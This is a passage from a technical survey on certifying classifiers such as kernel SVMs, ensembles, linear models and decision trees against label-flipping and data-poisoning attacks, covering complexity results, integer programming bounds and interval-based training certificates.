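which is negative only when $U = 0$. Flipping an edge example reverses its pull and helps the defender. Flipping a filler lowers the score by $2\beta$, and with enough fillers this is so little that $k$ such flips can't make up for one uncovered edge. An attack with $k$ flips therefore exists exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size $k$.

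For the triangle, with $q = 0.1$ and 290 fillers worth 0.01 each, the fillers add 2.9 to the score and the edges subtract 2.4, which leaves 0.5. Flipping one vertex lowers the score to 0.1, and flipping two lowers it to −0.1.

Finding the smallest attack on a kernel SVM is NP-complete, and certification is coNP-complete. The proof uses a specially built kernel, so it doesn't establish whether these problems are as hard for the tangent kernel of any particular network.

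### When every weight reaches its maximum

ScaLabelCert, from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, avoids the hard cases by making $C$ small. Suppose that

$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_{j=1}^n |Q_{ij}| \le 1,$$

so $C$ is at most one over the largest absolute row sum of the kernel matrix. Then setting every weight to $C$ is optimal, whatever the labels.

The proof follows from the limit $C$ on each weight. The score of any training example has absolute value at most $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$, which is at most 1 under ScaLabelCert's condition. The objective's rate of change as weight $i$ rises, $y_if(i)-1$, is therefore never positive, so raising a weight can't make the objective worse and all weights can go to their maximum. LabelCert already gave its solver $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}| - 1$ as an upper limit on this rate, and ScaLabelCert's condition is that this limit is zero or less for every example.

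In the reduction from vertex cover, $C$ is 1 and the largest row sum is $1+2q$, where $q$ can be any small positive constant. For general kernels, certification is therefore coNP-complete even when $C$ is allowed to exceed ScaLabelCert's limit by only 1%.

Below the limit, the constant $C$ multiplies every term of the score, so it doesn't affect the sign. The prediction is therefore the sign of $\sum_i y_iQ_{ti}$. Each label adds a fixed amount to this sum, so the attacker faces the additive problem again. An example's contribution is positive if it supports the current prediction, and flipping its label lowers the total by twice that contribution. The attacker flips labels from the largest contribution down, until the flipped contributions add up to more than half of the original total.

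Suppose six examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The total is 14, so the flipped contributions must add up to more than 7 to change the prediction. The largest is 5, which is not enough, but the largest two add up to 9, and flipping both brings the total to $14 - 18 = -4$. The minimum attack size is therefore two, and the exact radius is one. The example that contributes −1 already counts against the prediction, so flipping it would only raise the total.

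Sorting takes $O(n\log n)$ time. The method doesn't even need the full kernel matrix, because every sufficiently small $C$ gives the same predictions. It needs only the kernel values between the test input and the training examples. (If a total lands exactly on zero, the certificate depends on the rule for ties. LabelCert counts zero as a successful attack, while ScaLabelCert requires a negative total.)

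### Kernel regression needs no such condition

A wide network trained on squared error becomes a kernel regression, whose score is

$$f(t) = \sum_i y_i\,\big[(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}Q_t\big]_i,$$

where $Q_t$ lists the kernel values between the test input and the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation. The numbers in square brackets don't depend on the labels. Label flips are therefore additive for every $\lambda$, for the same reason that changed responses are additive in ordinary least squares. With two classes, the same sort gives the exact radius.

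The loss function alone makes this difference. Under the hinge loss, an example that the model already fits well loses its influence, and flipping a neighbour's label can restore it, whereas under squared error each example's influence is fixed in advance. But kernel regression requires computing the full $n \times n$ kernel matrix and solving a linear system, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues split the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets into parts before running it on them.

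### Several classes

With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Under ScaLabelCert's condition, one can take the score of class $c$ to be the sum of $Q_{ti}$ over the training examples labelled $c$, so the labels work like weighted votes.

To find the exact radius, the certifier takes each rival class $c'$ in turn and computes the fewest flips that would lift it above the predicted class $c^*$, ignoring all other classes. If an example has a positive kernel value, relabelling it from $c^*$ to $c'$ narrows the gap by twice that value, and relabelling it from a third class to $c'$ narrows the gap by the value once. An example with a negative kernel value helps the attacker most when it is labelled $c^*$. These effects are additive, so sorting the examples by their effect gives the minimum number of flips for each rival.

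The minimum attack size is the smallest of these minimums over all rival classes, even though we compute each one without considering the other classes. Any successful attack must lift some class above $c^*$, so no smaller attack can succeed. An attack of this size does succeed, because lifting a rival $c'$ above $c^*$ changes the prediction even if a third class ends up on top. The whole calculation takes $O(Kn\log n)$ time for $K$ classes.

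Forcing the model to predict one *chosen* class is a different problem, because that class has to beat every other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that this problem is NP-hard. In their appendix, they only write out an integer program with $nK$ yes-or-no variables and note that trying every combination takes exponential time, which doesn't prove NP-hardness.

When no kernel value is negative, the statement is false unless P equals NP, because *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) solves the same problem in polynomial time. In that paper's version, voters have different weights, and a briber can change at most $k$ votes to make a favourite candidate win. Always bribing the heaviest voters doesn't work, as *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* points out, because it may be better to bribe a leading rival's supporters.

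One can instead guess the score $T$ that no rival may exceed. The attacker takes the heaviest votes from each rival above $T$ until its score is at most $T$, then uses the remaining flips on the heaviest votes left. If the favourite now has at least $T$, the attack works. Only polynomially many values of $T$ need testing, namely the scores rivals have after losing their heaviest votes one by one.

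Negative kernel values make the problem NP-hard. Suppose four training examples have kernel values −5, −6, −7 and −8, and all carry the label D. Classes A and B each have a score of 13, from 130 examples with a kernel value of 0.1 each. The attacker's class has one example with a kernel value of 0.5, and the attacker can flip four labels. Relabelling the small examples barely changes the scores, so the attacker must relabel all four negative examples as A or B and bring both classes below 0.5. That works only if 5, 6, 7 and 8 can be split into two groups that each add up to 13, as 5 + 8 and 6 + 7 do.

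Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is called the *partition* problem. It stays NP-complete when both groups must have the same size. In that version, one can add a large constant to every number, which makes the numbers nearly equal and ensures that the attacker needs them all. So the hardness claim is correct in general, although the appendix doesn't prove it.

This hardness doesn't matter for a single model, because the radius depends only on the minimum number of label flips over all classes. An ensemble requires the minimum number of flips needed to produce each particular vote, so ScaLabelCert bounds that number from above and below. The sort that considers only one rival gives the lower bound, and a greedy search that flips labels until the chosen class wins gives the upper bound.

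### Measured costs for an ensemble

EnsembleCert, the second method from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, certifies ensembles whose base classifiers train on disjoint parts of the data, as in Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation. It replaces the unit-cost assumption with a table that lists, for each part and each class, the number of flips needed to make that part's classifier vote for that class. Here is an invented example with five parts:

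| Part | Current vote | Flips to get "cat" | Flips to get "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | dog | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | dog | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | cat | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | bird | 5 | 0 |

"Dog" wins with three votes, and ties go to the attacker. Counting votes certifies nothing here, because changing one vote could produce a 2–2 tie. According to the table, the way to do this with the fewest flips is to switch part 2's vote to "bird". That takes three flips, so the true radius is two.

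The table also shows why each rival can be compared with the winner alone. Bringing "cat" level with "dog" takes at least seven flips, which move parts 1 and 2 to "bird". But "bird" then has three votes, so "cat" doesn't win. Electing "cat" takes eight flips, so the calculation for "cat" is one flip too low. This error can't affect the certificate, because the calculation for "bird" finds an attack that needs even fewer flips.

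For each rival, the remaining problem is a *multiple-choice knapsack*. The attacker picks one option for every part and wants the combination that closes the gap with the least poisoning. For a part that votes for the winner, the attacker has three useful options: leave it alone, switch it to whichever other class takes the least poisoning and narrow the gap by one vote, or switch it to the rival and narrow the gap by two. For a part that votes for a third class, the attacker can leave it alone or switch it to the rival, which narrows the gap by one.

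Knapsack problems are NP-complete in general, but only because the numbers in them can be enormous. The standard method, dynamic programming, goes through the items one at a time and keeps a table of the best result for every possible total weight. If the weights have 50 digits, the table is far too long. Here the weights are votes, and each part narrows the gap by zero, one or two, so the table for 1,000 parts has at most 2,001 entries, whatever the flips cost. Once the costs are known, certifying a prediction takes $O(KN^2)$ time for $N$ parts and $K$ classes.

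The same boundary appears in elections. Bribery under plurality voting is easy if voters differ only in weight or only in price, but Faliszewski and colleagues show that it is NP-complete if they differ in both. The parts of an ordinary ensemble have equal votes, but some votes take more poisoned data to change than others. An ensemble that also gave some parts more weight could therefore be hard to certify exactly.

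For an ensemble with equal votes, even the smallest attack that makes a *chosen* class win can be computed in polynomial time. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) gives an algorithm for elections in which the price of bribing a voter depends on the new vote, as in EnsembleCert's table. The algorithm tries every possible final vote count for the chosen candidate. For each count, it caps the votes any rival can receive and finds the least expensive set of bribes by solving a minimum-cost flow problem.

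EnsembleCert returns the exact radius if the costs in the table are exact, and its certificate is still sound if they are lower bounds. The costs can also come from other methods, such as interval bounds on training, so the approach isn't limited to infinitely wide networks.

### Fewer parts, larger radii

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first converted the images into features using networks that had trained without labels, which a label-flipping attacker can't influence. The base classifiers were infinitely wide networks on top of these features. With well-regularised kernel regression, the median certified radius fell as the number of parts grew:

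| Data set | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ($\lambda = 100$) | 219 flips with 10 parts | 173 flips with 1,000 parts |
| MNIST ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 356 flips with 12 parts | 82 flips with 1,200 parts |

With very many parts, one flip is often enough to change a part's vote. The assumption that one flip is always enough is then nearly true, and EnsembleCert gives the same radius as counting votes.

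An SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, with $C$ below ScaLabelCert's limit, had some test predictions certified against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. A vote among models trained on 1,000 separate parts of the data can never certify against more than 500 flips. In distinguishing ones from sevens in MNIST, a single kernel regression still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best ensemble, which had 10 parts, had fallen to zero.

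The loan example helps explain why a single model can be more robust. Overturning Ann's prediction took four flips, two in each of two piles. If the lender had put all nine salaried records in one pile, the attacker would have needed five flips to outnumber the "repaid" labels. An attacker can ignore almost half of an ensemble's parts, so the good labels in those parts don't protect the prediction. With many equal parts and additive effects, this roughly halves the number of flips needed.

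This reasoning depends on each base classifier already being hard to change. With weak regularisation ($\lambda = 0.01$) on CIFAR-10, the median radius *rose* almost in proportion to the number of parts. A few flips could then change a base classifier however much data it had, and splitting the data limited the damage. The trend reversed somewhere between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$. For SVMs with a small $C$, the median on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on the number of parts until the measured number of flips needed to change a base classifier dropped to one.

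The medians count only test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A model that gets many inputs wrong but classifies the rest with high confidence can have a high median, so the medians need to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

### What the sort costs

Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy because, when every weight equals $C$, the SVM no longer learns which examples matter. A thousand near-copies of one image would each get full weight, whereas an ordinary SVM gives little or no weight to examples it already fits well.

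Mohgaonkar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to check how the limit affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was the same for all values of $C$ below the limit, as it must be. They describe this accuracy as competitive with that at larger values, but their appendix shows the comparison only as curves, without accuracy figures. On MNIST the limit is on the order of 100, so the condition rules out very little.

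LabelCert's running times also suggest that a larger $C$ makes certification harder. With $C = 0.0001$, exact certificates for all six classes of Citeseer took between one and 30 minutes each. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not compute them in reasonable time for Cora-ML, another citation network, although it had only 70 labelled papers compared with Citeseer's 120. They attribute this to the larger values of $C$ (0.003 and 0.004). A relaxed version, which lets the attacker poison each class's classifier separately, took about 20 minutes per paper on average. On Citeseer, its results were within 0.6 percentage points of the exact ones.

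The certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks, which nobody can train directly. For a real network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the score differs from the kernel model's score by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}\right)$$

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $w$ grows. The fraction is about 0.09 for 10,000 units and 0.014 for a million, but the bound also contains a constant that theorists haven't worked out. Without it, one can't tell whether a given network is wide enough, so the radius computed from the kernel is not a proved certificate for that network.

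A small $C$ makes this problem worse. A more detailed bound from Sabanayagam and colleagues allows an error inversely proportional to $C$, while the scores in ScaLabelCert's range shrink in proportion to $C$. The strong regularisation that makes the sort possible therefore makes it harder to show that a real network and its kernel model agree on a prediction.

For the CIFAR-10 results, one can avoid the infinite width by training a linear model directly. The network in those experiments has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so without biases its tangent kernel is a multiple of the ordinary inner product of the features. The certified model is then a linear classifier on fixed features. Training it as a linear SVM or a ridge regression gives a finite model for which the certificate is exact.

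## Exact answers from integer programming

LabelCert and the collective certificates for voting ensembles both use a general-purpose integer programming solver for their final search. These solvers can often solve NP-hard problems, and they return something useful even when they run out of time. Gupta and colleagues use one to bound the robustness of linear classifiers, and Sosnin and colleagues encode an entire training run as one integer program.

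### Branch and bound

Suppose a nearest-neighbour model has four training examples that an attacker can relabel and six test inputs, one for each pair of these examples. Flipping either label in a pair overturns the prediction for that pair's test input. To find the fewest flips that overturn all six predictions, let $\delta_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\min\; \delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3+\delta_4 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i+\delta_j \ge 1 \text{ for every pair}, \qquad \delta_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

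The solver begins with a *relaxation*, which lets each $\delta_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation is a linear program, so it is fast to solve. Its best solution sets every $\delta_i$ to 1/2, for a total of two flips. Every real attack is also a solution to the relaxation, so no attack can use fewer than two flips. Flipping any three labels works, so the minimum is two or three.

To find out which, the solver *branches* on one variable. If the attacker leaves label 1 alone, the other three must all flip. If the attacker flips label 1, the relaxation for the remaining three labels adds 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Flips come in whole numbers, so this branch also needs at least three, and the minimum is three. On larger problems, this method, called *branch and bound*, keeps splitting branches and discards any branch whose relaxation shows that it can't beat the best attack found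 so far.

The number of branches can grow exponentially, but the solver has valid limits on the minimum attack size whenever it stops. The best attack found gives an upper limit, and the lowest bound among the open branches, known as the dual bound, gives a lower limit. In the example, stopping before the first branching would still have certified one flip. If the program instead fixes the budget and maximises the damage, any attack gives a lower limit on the maximum damage and the dual bound gives an upper limit.

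The interval between the two limits can be useful on its own. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studies an attacker who adds 5% to 20% more training examples with fixed labels and chooses their features to maximise the model's loss on the clean data. None of the paper's 128 one-hour runs proved that an attack was optimal. With the better formulation, however, the solver proved upper limits on the loss that were 4.2% to 78.3% above the loss from the best attack found, depending on the data set and budget. On data about genuine and forged banknotes, with 5% extra examples, the best attack found led to a loss of 210, and the solver proved that no attack could push it above 249.

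The 4.2% figure is less impressive than it looks. It comes from stock-market data on which even a model trained on clean data barely beats random guessing, and a simple formula gives the same figure without any search.

### An integer program for linear classifiers

Gupta and colleagues' robustness $r$ is the smallest number of flips that lets some linear classifier fit every label and give the test input $x_t$ the attacker's label $y_t$. Computing it is NP-complete, but the integer program is short. Its variables are the weights $w$, the bias $b$ and one indicator $\delta_i$ per training example, which is 1 if the attacker flips that label:

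$$\begin{aligned}
\min\;& \textstyle\sum_i \delta_i \quad\text{subject to}\\
& y_t(w\cdot x_t+b)\ge\epsilon,\\
& y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+M\delta_i\ge\epsilon \quad\text{for every } i,\\
& y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-M(1-\delta_i)\le-\epsilon \quad\text{for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny margin and $M$ is a large constant. If $\delta_i=0$, the second line forces the classifier to agree with label $i$. If $\delta_i=1$, the added $M$ means the second line holds whatever the classifier predicts, and the third line forces the classifier to disagree with the label. Constraints switched on and off this way are called *big-M constraints*.

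Big-M constraints are convenient, but they give weak relaxations. With Gupta and colleagues' values, $M=1000$ and $\epsilon=10^{-10}$, the solver can set all the weights to zero and the bias to $\epsilon y_t$. It then needs only $\delta_i = 2\times10^{-13}$ for each training label that differs from $y_t$. On the handwritten digits, with 1,404 training examples, the relaxed total is less than a billionth of a flip. The first dual bound is therefore practically zero, and the solver has to raise it almost entirely by branching.

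### RobustRange

Gupta and colleagues' tool RobustRange avoids solving the full program. For the lower bound, it splits the training set at random into disjoint parts, computes the robustness $r_j$ of each part for the same test input, and adds up the results.

This sum can't exceed $r$. Take a classifier that gives $x_t$ the label $y_t$ and disagrees with only $r$ training labels, and let $d_j$ be the number of those disagreements in part $j$. The same classifier is a permitted solution for each part, so $r_j\le d_j$, and adding up gives

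$$\sum_j r_j\le\sum_j d_j=r.$$

The sum is usually lower than the exact answer because each part may have a different best classifier, while a real attack has to use a single classifier for all parts. Merging two parts never lowers the bound, but it makes the integer programs harder to solve.

For the upper bound, RobustRange adds $n+1$ copies of the test input, all labelled $y_t$, to the $n$ training examples and trains an ordinary linear classifier. A classifier that minimised the number of errors on this set would have to predict $y_t$ for the test input, because misclassifying the copies would add $n+1$ errors, while always predicting $y_t$ would make at most $n$. Actual training minimises a different loss, so the tool checks the prediction. If it is $y_t$, the number of original training labels the classifier gets wrong is at least $r$. The tool trains ten classifiers and keeps the smallest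 such count.

The table below shows the averages for eight of the 15 data sets. Gupta and colleagues used various numbers of parts, including 20, 100, 250 and 1,000, but did not say which they used for each data set, so the fourth column shows the size of each part assuming there were 20. BERT is a neural network that turns text into numerical features.

| Data set | Features | Training examples | Examples per part, if 20 parts | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
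|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 1,404 | 70 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Letters | 16 | 1,335 | 67 | 0.68 | 38.16 |
| Loans | 18 | 11,200 | 560 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Census Income | 41 | 80,136 | 4,007 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |
| Tweets, word counts | 300 | 18,000 | 900 | 7.70 | 4,256.26 |
| Essays, word counts | 300 | 11,678 | 584 | 0.00 | 495.90 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 768 | 6,920 | 346 | 0.00 | 1,141.54 |
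| Emotions, BERT | 768 | 11,678 | 584 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 |

Both bounds are fast to compute, averaging under four minutes per test input for the lower and under two for the upper. But the intervals are very wide, and the averages don't show how unevenly the lower bounds are spread. On Census Income, the lower bound was zero for about 85% of test inputs and above 500 for 5% of them.

Many of the upper bounds mainly reflect noisy labels. For the tweets, the average upper bound is 4,256 label flips, nearly a quarter of the training set, and the standard deviation across test inputs is only 51. Most of those flips are probably labels that any linear classifier would get wrong, whatever the test input.

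Flipping the labels used to derive an upper bound doesn't guarantee a successful attack on a trained model. When Gupta and colleagues flipped those labels and retrained, the test input got the attacker's label in 100% of the tweet cases (a rate of 1.00 to two decimal places), 33% of the Census Income cases and 17% of the digit cases.

### Why the lower bounds collapse

A part with no more training examples than features adds nothing to the bound if its points are in general position, because a linear classifier can then fit any labels, including $y_t$ for the test input. When the film reviews are split into 20 or more parts, each part has at most 346 examples, and there are 768 features, so the lower bound must be zero unless some points are in special positions, such as duplicates.

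Parts somewhat larger than this also contribute little. Linear classifiers can produce exactly half of all possible labellings of $2(d+1)$ points in general position, and real labels are usually easier to fit than random ones. With 300 features, $2(d+1)$ is 602. Even when the essays are split into only 20 parts, each part has fewer than 602 points, and the average bound is zero. Splitting the tweets into 20 parts would put more than 602 points in each, and their bound is 7.70.

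The digits and letters need another explanation, since with 20 parts, each part would have about four times as many examples as features. For the digits, the average $r$ is at most 10.79, or about half a necessary flip per part, so most parts can avoid flips by using their own classifier. For the letters, the upper bound on $r$ allows nearly two flips per part, but the lower bounds average 0.68 in total. The true $r$ may be well below the upper bound, or the parts may have been smaller.

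The emotion data give the strangest result. With 584 examples per part and 768 features, the lower bound should be near zero, but it averages 560. Duplicate texts with conflicting labels could raise it, but by roughly the same amount for every test input, which doesn't fit the standard deviation of 1,086. The table may contain an error, since it lists 11,678 training texts and 1,298 test inputs for this data set, the same as for the essays, while the word-count version of the emotion data has 9,025 and 1,003.

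### A margin smaller than the solver's tolerance

Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so they allow small violations of the constraints. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, has a default tolerance of $10^{-6}$, according to its manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. Costa and colleagues used the same value with SCIP, the open-source solver in RobustRange. The margin $\epsilon=10^{-10}$ is ten thousand times smaller than this tolerance.

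At that tolerance, a classifier with all weights and the bias equal to zero satisfies the program without any flips, because it gives every input a score of zero and violates each margin by only $10^{-10}$. A solver could therefore report a robustness of zero for any data set. The nonzero averages show that this doesn't always happen, and Gurobi explains that its solver doesn't specifically search for solutions that are feasible only within the tolerance. But whether the solver finds one may depend on how it simplifies the problem.

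The indicators cause a similar problem. A solver with an integrality tolerance of $10^{-6}$ treats $\delta_i=10^{-6}$ as zero. With $M=1000$, the classifier can then miss the required score by $M\delta_i=0.001$, which is ten million times the margin.

These errors admit too many solutions, so they can only make the computed minimum too small, which is safe for a lower bound. Raising $\epsilon$ to 1 and keeping $M=1000$ would avoid them, but the program would then exclude classifiers whose largest score is more than about a thousand times their smallest. One of those might need the fewest flips, so the lower bound could be above $r$ and therefore unsound. Rounding errors can also make a bound unsound if they lead the solver to discard a branch that contains a smaller attack.

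*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an exact mode for linear integer programs that uses no tolerances. It can write a proof of the search for a separate program to check, although the proof doesn't cover the simplifications made before the search. On a standard set of benchmark problems with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances, compared with 342 for the default mode, and was roughly ten times slower. It might still be fast enough for RobustRange, since many of its parts are small.

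### A whole training run as one program

Sosnin and colleagues certify models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Their program contains the poisoned data, every training step and the final test. It has the following variables:

- **Data.** Each training example has poisoned features $\tilde x_i$, a poisoned label $\tilde y_i\in\{0,1\}$ and a switch $s_i\in\{0,1\}$. If $s_i=0$, the example must stay unchanged. The switches may add up to at most the poisoning budget.
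- **Training.** Each step has its own weights $\theta^{(t)}$. For every example in the batch, there are variables for the model's output, the loss and the gradients. A yes-or-no variable $h_i^{(t)}$ records whether the example's hinge loss is positive, and each ReLU needs another to record whether it is active.
- **Testing.** Each test input has an output under the final weights and a yes-or-no variable for its predicted class.

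For a linear model, with the bias treated as the weight of a constant feature, the constraint for one training step is

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}+\frac{\alpha}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}(2\tilde y_i-1)\,h_i^{(t)}\,\tilde x_i,$$

where $B_t$ is the batch and $\alpha$ the step size. (Sosnin and colleagues print the derivative of the loss as $-2\tilde yh$ instead of $-(2\tilde y-1)h$. Examples with the label 0 would then have no effect on training, so this is presumably a slip.)

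The objective is the number of test errors, so the dual bound is a collective certificate. The objective can also be the training loss, or the number of errors on chosen inputs only. The starting weights and the order of the data are constants in the program, so a different random seed would require a new program.

These integer programs grow quickly. In one experiment on the Iris flower data, Sosnin and colleagues trained a five-parameter model on 80 examples for four passes and tested it on 20. The program needs 500 yes-or-no variables: 320 for the hinge loss, 80 for switches, 80 for labels and 20 for test predictions. Adding a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs would require another 32,000 for the training run alone.

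### Splitting ranges as well as yes-or-no choices

When the attacker can change features, the program multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, which makes it a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). Unlike the products in LabelCert, these products each contain two continuous variables, so linear constraints can't express them exactly.

A solver can still enclose such a product between linear bounds. If $u$ and $v$ both lie between 0 and 2, the standard bounds, called McCormick envelopes, allow the product at $u=v=1$ to be anything from 0 to 2. If the solver splits the range of $u$ at 1, the bounds for each half allow only the exact value, 1, at that point. *Spatial* branch and bound keeps splitting ranges until the error is small enough.

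Wider ranges weaken the dual bound, and the ranges widen from step to step in a training run. Sosnin and colleagues narrow them before the main search by solving smaller problems to find how high or low the model's outputs on the test inputs can go. This allows smaller big-M constants. Doing this for each of 20 test inputs would mean solving 40 problems, so they introduce one artificial input that stands for the whole test set and solve only two.

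Their other improvement handles attackers who can replace training examples with arbitrary ones. The basic program must allow for an extreme value at every example, even though the attacker can replace only a few. The improved version keeps the clean examples' ranges narrow by computing their gradients separately from those of a few freely chosen examples. It then uses yes-or-no variables to swap the freely chosen examples' gradients in for clean ones in the weight update.

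Costa and colleagues' formulation also confines the products to the poisoned examples. Narrowing the ranges of the model's coefficients hardly improved its dual bounds, because the ranges for the poisoned examples stayed almost as wide.

Sosnin and colleagues also speed up the search for attacks. A separate program swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones, retrains many candidate models in parallel on a graphics processor, and passes any better attack it finds to the solver. On the Iris data with eight arbitrary replacements, narrower ranges improved the dual bound but hardly helped find better attacks. Adding the retraining search produced strong attacks quickly and greatly reduced the time to prove the best one optimal.

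### How far exact solving gets

All of Sosnin and colleagues' experiments used a single linear layer, between 80 and 320 training examples, and a one-hour limit per problem. On Halfmoons, an artificial data set of 100 training examples in two interlocking crescents, the solver proved optimality only for attacks with fewer than six label flips. For six or more flips, its dual bound still gave a valid certificate.

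Five flips is only slightly beyond the reach of brute force. There are about 79 million ways to flip at most five of 100 labels, and a processor that could retrain 100,000 of these tiny models per second would try them all in 13 minutes. The retraining search already proves optimality for budgets of up to about four flips by trying every combination. An integer program has a clearer advantage when the attacker can shift features or numerical labels continuously, because there are then infinitely many possible attacks.

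The largest budget in the experiments was much higher. On a diabetes regression data set, the solver found the optimal way to shift 50 of 320 training responses by up to 0.5 each, although there are roughly $10^{59}$ ways to choose the 50. The attacker aimed to maximise the total training loss, and the best attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling down.

Certifying a single prediction of this model wouldn't require a solver. With squared error and fixed features, every gradient step is linear in the responses, so the effects of changing individual responses on the final prediction add up, and sorting those effects is enough. The diabetes problem requires a solver because its objective is a sum of squares, in which the changes interact.

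At this size, exact solving is mainly useful for research. It can show what a worst-case attack looks like and how far a faster attack falls short of it. Retraining the model on the poisoned data is enough to check an attack, but a certificate depends on the solver's dual bound, which is subject to numerical tolerances. SCIP's exact mode would avoid these tolerances, but it doesn't handle quadratic constraints.

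Exact answers also show how loose other certificates are. Sosnin and colleagues report that earlier incomplete methods, including their own Abstract Gradient Training, certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting they tried. The new program's dual bound is never weaker than these methods' bounds, because it starts from the same ranges. But Sosnin and colleagues attribute the 0% to using smaller data sets than the earlier work did. In the Iris experiment, one poisoned example makes up a twentieth of its batch, so the looseness measured there may not carry over to a data set with thousands of examples.

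## Certificates that avoid the exact problem

Exact solving has only worked for models with one linear layer and a few hundred training examples. For larger models, researchers have found two ways to avoid the exact problem. The first keeps the learner and computes a set that contains every model an attacker could produce, along with some that no attack produces. If all the models in this set agree on a prediction, no permitted attack can change it. The second replaces the learner with one whose structure makes a guarantee easy to prove. Deep Partition Aggregation does this by training separate models on separate parts of the data.

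### Removing examples from a decision tree

The method of Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni for decision trees is an early example of the first approach. A decision tree sorts inputs using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and predicts the most common label among the training examples with the same answers. The certificate covers an attacker who may have added up to $n$ examples to the training set $T$. The prediction is safe if removing any $n$ examples from $T$ would leave it unchanged.

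There are too many such sets to list, so the method represents them all by the pair $(T, n)$ and trains on the pair. It follows only the path the test input takes through the tree. At each step, an ordinary learner picks the question that best separates the labels. Removing examples could change which question is best, so the method computes an interval for each question's score and keeps every question that could be the best.

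Suppose the budget is 10 and either of two questions could be chosen. With the first, the test input lands among 36 sevens and 4 ones. With the second, it lands among the same 40 examples plus 8 more sevens and 12 more ones. Removing 10 sevens leaves 26 against 4 with the first question and 34 against 16 with the second, so the prediction is "seven" either way.

Keeping all such cases separate takes a lot of computation in deep trees. The method can merge them, but the merged pair needs a larger budget. It contains 60 examples, and it must allow 30 of them to be missing in order to include the first case with ten removals. Removing 30 of the 44 sevens leaves 14, fewer than the 16 ones, so the certificate fails even though no real attack succeeds.

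### An interval for every weight

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to models trained by gradient descent. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight in the network. At each training step, it calculates the range each gradient could fall in, given the current limits and the attacker's options, and widens the limits accordingly.

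For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$, and all four training examples have $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The loss is half the squared error, so the average gradient is $w$ minus the average label. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.5. The attacker can shift one label by up to 1, so the average label is between 1.75 and 2.25.

1. In the first step, the gradient lies between −2.25 and −1.75. Subtracting half of it from zero gives a weight between 0.875 and 1.125.
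2. In the second step, the lowest possible gradient is $0.875 - 2.25 = -1.375$, and the highest is $1.125 - 1.75 = -0.625$. The new lower limit is the old one minus half the highest gradient, or $0.875 + 0.3125 = 1.1875$. The new upper limit is $1.125 + 0.6875 = 1.8125$.

No attack can produce all of these weights. If the average label is 1.75, the second step gives exactly 1.3125, and if it is 2.25, the result is 1.6875. The interval is too wide because its lower limit combines the smallest weight with a gradient that only the largest weight could have. The error grows with every step:

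| Steps | Computed interval | Weights an attack can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.88 to 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.19 to 1.81 | 1.31 to 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.86 to 2.89 | 1.64 to 2.11 |
| 6 | −0.63 to 4.57 | 1.72 to 2.21 |
| 10 | −12.2 to 16.2 | 1.75 to 2.25 |

After six steps, the interval no longer shows that the prediction for $x = 1$ is positive. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) show in *FullCert* that, in general, the width of the new interval is the old width plus the step size times the width of the gradient's interval, so it can never shrink. They also show that the usual argument that gradient descent converges no longer holds once the interval reaches the optimum. In the example, this happens at the second step.

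Networks with many weights have a second source of error. To limit the effect of $n$ poisoned examples on a gradient, Abstract Gradient Training picks the $n$ most harmful ones separately for each weight, whereas a real attacker has to use the same $n$ for all of them. It also allows $n$ poisoned examples in every batch, but its guarantee covers only $n$ in the whole data set, because the attacker might put them all in one batch.

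An attacker who can insert arbitrary examples could make a gradient as large as they like, so no finite interval would contain it. Training therefore has to clip each example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and the resulting certificate does not apply to the unclipped learner.

### When the intervals are useful

After training, the certifier computes the highest and lowest score each class could get from any weights within the final limits. The prediction is certified if the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score. With plain intervals, the whole procedure typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Limits based on linear bounds take more computation and are tighter for deep networks but not always for shallow ones, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both kinds and keep the tighter.

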